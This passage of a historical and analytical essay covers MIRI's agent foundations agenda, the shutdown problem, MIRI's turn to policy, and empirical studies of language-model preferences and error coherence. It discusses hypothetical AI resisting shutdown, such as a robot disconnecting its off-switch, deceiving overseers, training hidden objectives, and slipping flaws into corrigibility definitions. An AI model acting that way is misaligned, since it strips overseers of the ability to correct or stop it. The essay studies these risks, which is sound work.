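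*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also favours incomplete preferences, but its AI cares whether a person wants it to stop. The paper models shutdown as a game in which the person tells the AI their preferences, both about the work and about stopping, and the AI tries to satisfy them. One condition keeps the two kinds of preference separate. This resembles POST, but it wouldn't help with an AI that had learned to want paperclips.

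Even a perfectly neutral agent would lack some of what MIRI asked for in 2015. The cauldron robot disconnected its shutdown button because maintaining the wire took a little time. A neutral robot would do the same, since maintenance makes its work slightly worse however long it runs and otherwise affects only when it shuts down. POST also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't build other agents that resist shutdown. In the discussion under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, one of the researchers conceded this, but argued that the easiest agents to build would be exact copies, which would also be neutral. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to avoid an early shutdown by hiding what it was doing. But a reader pointed out that an agent with bad goals would expect people to interfere while it was running, and might deceive them to prevent that, even if it had no preference about when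 they switched it off.

Thornley expects POST to be easier to train reliably than good values, because POST is a simple condition and trainers can observe exactly how long a run lasts. Nobody has yet compared how well the two carry over to new situations.

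## 2018 to 2026: The agenda after machine learning produced capable AI

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put most of its effort into finding an alternative to neural networks for building AI. Thornley's group, by contrast, trains neural networks to test its theory.

### From new foundations to a campaign for a halt

In the *2018 Update*, Soares described the project as a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". MIRI wanted a method as general as gradient descent, but one that people could understand and aim. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas and kept the results private by default because they feared speeding up dangerous AI. Soares didn't expect the new methods to match neural networks for speed, or to classify cat pictures any time soon. Work on agent foundations continued, and Soares mentioned stumbling on a solution to the original version of the problem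 of trusting a smarter successor.

MIRI's researchers found their own progress hard to forecast. According to MIRI's *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018), they had expected little progress in 2016 on Vingean reflection and a good deal on value learning and error tolerance, but the opposite happened. In the 2018 announcement, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the new project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, since most of the work is secret. The failure is therefore poor evidence about whether advanced AI will resemble a coherent agent, though it does count against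 the hope that a small group could replace gradient descent within a few years.

Some of MIRI's public work had meanwhile moved away from the textbook maximizer. Demski's essay "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions" kept coherent expectations but dropped the idea that an agent must calculate utility from a complete description of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism" for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true one. Roughly, such an agent keeps a whole set C of probability distributions and picks the action a with the best worst case:

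max over a of min over P in C of E_P[U | a]

Suppose a bold action is worth 10 under one distribution and 0 under another, while a cautious one is worth 4 under both. An agent that gave the two distributions equal weight would expect 5 from the bold action and take it. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0 and 4, and takes the cautious action. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump is meant to exploit this avoidance of gambles with unknown odds.

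In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed its priorities again and would concentrate on persuading governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One reason was that its leaders now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate was nine years until general AI. Another reason was that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. The table condenses the announcement's history of MIRI's priorities.

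| Years | MIRI's main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with rationality and existential risk |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the wider alignment field get started |
| 2017 to 2020 | New, engineering-heavy research directions |
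| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for better plans and writing up its views |
| From 2023 | Policy and communication |

By this account, agent foundations was MIRI's first priority for only about four years, although a team worked on it for much longer. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented from the 2024 decision in a footnote. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted MIRI to use its experience with agent foundations to produce theory that could support safety standards.

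### Where the researchers went

The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

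Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't secured funding. He set up a Patreon page so the public could support his work directly. Someone who was helping the group find a new legal home reported that most of them would probably get one, but that they hadn't agreed on leaders or an agenda. An umbrella organization for individual researchers seemed the most likely result. The work has continued on a smaller scale and is more scattered. Demski co-wrote "Understanding Trust" in 2025, and much of the recent work on incomplete preferences, including Thornley's, comes from people who were never on MIRI's team.

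Funding for this kind of research is also harder to trace than it was. In 2020, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder concerned with existential risk, gave $903,000 and then awarded a further $563,000. Those grants paid for the whole organization. MIRI still has a budget of similar size, but little of it goes to this kind of research. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and $8 million in 2026. About $2.3 million of the 2026 budget was for "research", which consists largely of governance work. MIRI said it supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. Its fundraiser for 2026 aimed for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million.

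Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published that November, contains a draft of the kind of treaty MIRI wants. MIRI's latest posts, from the autumn of 2026, are all about policy and public warning. MIRI once treated the shutdown problem as a puzzle about utility functions, and now uses it in arguments addressed to governments. One memo argues that AI agents will probably soon be able to operate without people, so nobody should count on being able to shut them down.

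A commenter on the 2024 news asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause, wouldn't sponsor research on the problems that people would need to solve during it. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the staff member was glad that the work existed. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should first find ways to make humans smarter, and then leave alignment to those smarter humans.

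### The forecast about which systems would matter

Capable AI came from large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and their makers didn't need a theory of ideal reasoning. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisors had said that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to help if AI developed this way.

People dispute what MIRI had predicted, including in the comments under its 2025 fundraising post. A critic there recalled Yudkowsky saying around 2015 that symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, was more likely than deep learning to lead to general intelligence. The critic later found the old exchanges and warned that this recollection was unreliable. Yudkowsky seems to have doubted both approaches. Another commenter quoted his opinion from 2008 that traditional symbolic systems wouldn't produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. Clara Collier,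 in a review of the 2025 book quoted in the same discussion, wrote that he was sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted that this was a mistake.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI's concern never depended on whether AI used deep learning or symbolic methods. The employee argued that any system powerful enough to end wars and invent longevity technology will be very hard to make safe, and that using networks nobody understands makes this harder. This is a fair defence of MIRI's warning, but a weaker defence of its research programme. MIRI spent about four years on an alternative to gradient descent, which would have helped only if the people building powerful AI had adopted it.

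MIRI had recognized that this could happen. In 2018, Soares worried that gradient descent might produce general AI before anyone had the concepts needed to aim it. MIRI's research depended on having enough time to develop those concepts, and its own leaders concluded that there was not enough.

Collier's more awkward point was that MIRI's conclusions hardly changed when the technology did. Today's models learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and this might make them safer than the machines Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. The employee answered that the book's online supplement deals with this at length. Another commenter thought any such answer had to depend on how actual AI works. Omohundro had told his audience in 2008 that such details didn't matter, a claim researchers can test only by studying what trained systems do.

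### Consistent answers in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models' stated preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often each outcome won. Then they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the formula

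P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns a gap in utility into a probability.

In the largest models, the chance that a set of three outcomes formed a cycle like the taxi rider's was below 1%. It would be 25% if a model settled every pair by flipping a coin. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, and a utility function fitted them better. Nobody had trained the models to satisfy the axioms, so this is a success for the prediction that more capable systems will look more coherent.

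It is weaker evidence about completeness. Suppose a model always prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but picks pistachio about half the time against either, a pattern that Thornley regards as a gap in preferences. The formula can still fit these choices if the mint with chips has an average of 1, the plain mint 0 and the pistachio 0.5, with spreads of 0.2, 0.2 and 5. The mint with chips then beats plain mint 99.98% of the time, while pistachio loses to the mint with chips 54% of the time and to plain mint 46%. The fit looks good even though the large spread hides a missing preference. Larger models are more decisive, which suggests that such gaps become rarer, but a question that allows only "A" or "B" is a poor way to look for them.

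Stated preferences also needn't lead to action. A film critic can rank 500 films without wanting to make any of them. Mazeika and colleagues ask separately whether models act to maximize their utilities. That question matters more for the coherence argument, which is about AI that gives up nothing it wants. Consistent rankings don't show that a model would trade anything for the outcomes it ranks highest, or resist being switched off to get them.

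The researchers put the utilities to practical use by retraining a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including on scenarios outside the training data. They used the utility function to describe what to change and machine learning to change it, whereas Yudkowsky had presented the two as alternatives in his Stanford talk.

### Errors that vary from run to run

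Sohl-Dickstein had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent systems might be less coherent, and later helped to test the idea on AI. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

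error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers vary. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

For example, suppose a model writes a program that passes a certain test in 70% of runs. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 0.3. The bias is 0.3, so squared bias accounts for 0.09 of the error and variance for the other 0.21. The error-incoherence is 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7, which equals the pass rate, as it does for any pass rate below 100%. On a single pass-or-fail test, a model therefore scores as more incoherent as it improves, until it stops failing altogether.

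That arithmetic doesn't easily explain the clearest result. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were more scattered on the questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These tended to be the harder questions, but difficulty wasn't the whole explanation. When the researchers split the answers to each question into longer and shorter ones, the longer ones were more scattered, although both groups scored about equally well. Yet giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the scatter. Perhaps models reason for longer when they can't find a clear approach, and the length itself doesn't cause the scatter.

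Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer minimizing a simple mathematical function. As these networks grew, variance came to account for most of their error. They concluded that future AI failures may more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

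"Incoherence" here refers to how much of a model's error varies from run to run, not to whether the model breaks the axioms. A taxi rider who makes the same losing round trip every day breaks them but has an error-incoherence of 0, because the mistake never varies. A perfectly coherent agent may have a high error-incoherence if it is indifferent between two answers, picks at random, and the graders accept only one. The study therefore can't show whether these models have a utility function. It bears more directly on whether they behave as though they were steadily pursuing one, and on hard tasks they often don't. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run.

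The models fall short of Yudkowsky's standard of epistemic efficiency relative to anyone who can run them many times and combine the answers, because the combined answer will be better than a single run's. This is true even if their errors are pure scatter, whose direction nobody can predict. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining answers reduces this scatter.

The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over many answers to find a model's preferences, which removes most of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues wanted to measure. A model could have orderly preferences on average and still act on them erratically in any one run. Both studies used models that newer systems have far surpassed, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future. The studies don't settle whether his description of such AI is correct, but they give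 some support for orderly preferences and rather less for steady pursuit of a goal.

### What experimenters took up

In 2025, MIRI's research page displayed three papers on alignment: "Corrigibility", "Logical Induction" and one on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. Only "Corrigibility" has an obvious successor in experiments on trained models. Researchers now test language models for corrigibility, as in the ShutdownMod trials, and Mazeika and colleagues include it among the properties they study.

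The worry about hidden objectives also carried over into machine learning research. In 2018, MIRI's list of recent agent foundations work included a forthcoming paper by Hubinger, Garrabrant and others called "The Inner Alignment Problem", which became "Risks from Learned Optimization". Experimenters later built the kind of model the paper warned about. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to identify it, and three succeeded.

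Logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection have had no comparable success. Both subjects are still relevant, since language models estimate the answers to sums they haven't worked out and AI systems help to write their successors. But the people who build these systems haven't needed a logical inductor or a way around Löb's theorem. An experimenter can test whether any model stops when told to, whatever its design, whereas the Löbian obstacle in its original form arises only for a machine that acts on formal proofs, and nobody is deploying one.

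### A wrong turn or unfinished work

Some critics think the focus on ideal agents held the field back. One commenter on the 2024 strategy announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic picture. The commenter compared them to physicists of the late 1800s who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. If the picture of a coherent maximizer was wrong in some important way, nearly everyone would have made the same mistake.

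The commenter wanted more theory, though, from people with more varied starting points. They thought it was possible to solve alignment, or become much less confused about it, within ten years. The MIRI employee who defended the organization in 2025 called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. MIRI, too, said it ended its support because of the lack of time, and it hasn't said that the problems were the wrong ones.

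It is hard to show that the agenda did much damage. MIRI never spent more than $7.7 million a year between 2019 and 2024, and only part of that went to agent foundations. Any larger harm would have come from talented people studying decision theory when they might have studied neural networks, and nobody has counted those people. It is also hard to show that the theory was needed, because no one can point to a failure in a deployed system that a finished theory of counterfactuals would have prevented. The ideas of hidden objectives and resistance to shutdown have been useful so far, and developing them took careful thought about agents but not a complete theory.

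### Leaving the mathematics to machines

One of the agenda's criteria for choosing a problem was that it could not safely be left to an early advanced AI. AI systems have since settled major open problems in mathematics. MIRI's Joe Rogero wrote a memo about one case, in which an internal OpenAI model autonomously disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) recommended the memo for what it says about AI capabilities, in a newsletter that also called for a global halt.

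The test now looks mistaken for part of the agenda. A sound proof checker rejects any supposed proof of a false theorem, even one from a machine with a motive to deceive its programmers. People could ask such a machine for a logical inductor that learns faster, or for a proof that no utility function meets all the shutdown requirements in some formal model, and use the answer without having to trust the machine.

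People relying on an AI's proofs would have to trust somebody's choice of what to prove. Soares and colleagues' correction for the shutdown button worked exactly as its formula specified, and the robot still disconnected the wire. An AI could supply a definition of corrigibility with a subtler flaw of that kind, along with a valid proof that some design satisfies it. People might miss the flaw, and a deceptive AI would have a reason to put it there. Other AI systems could help by searching for counterexamples, but somebody would still have to judge whether a strange case matters. The agenda's warning therefore applies much better to definitions than to proofs.

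Faster proofs also weaken MIRI's stated reason for stopping, that the work went too slowly. How much they weaken it depends on how much of the time went into solving problems rather than formulating them. Soares wrote in 2018 that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and theorem provers mainly help with solving a problem once it has been stated precisely.

The supporter who was helping the departing team in 2024 wanted this kind of research to be ready for when AI could help with it. That time seems to have come, but none of the celebrated AI proofs of 2026 is about a problem from the agenda.
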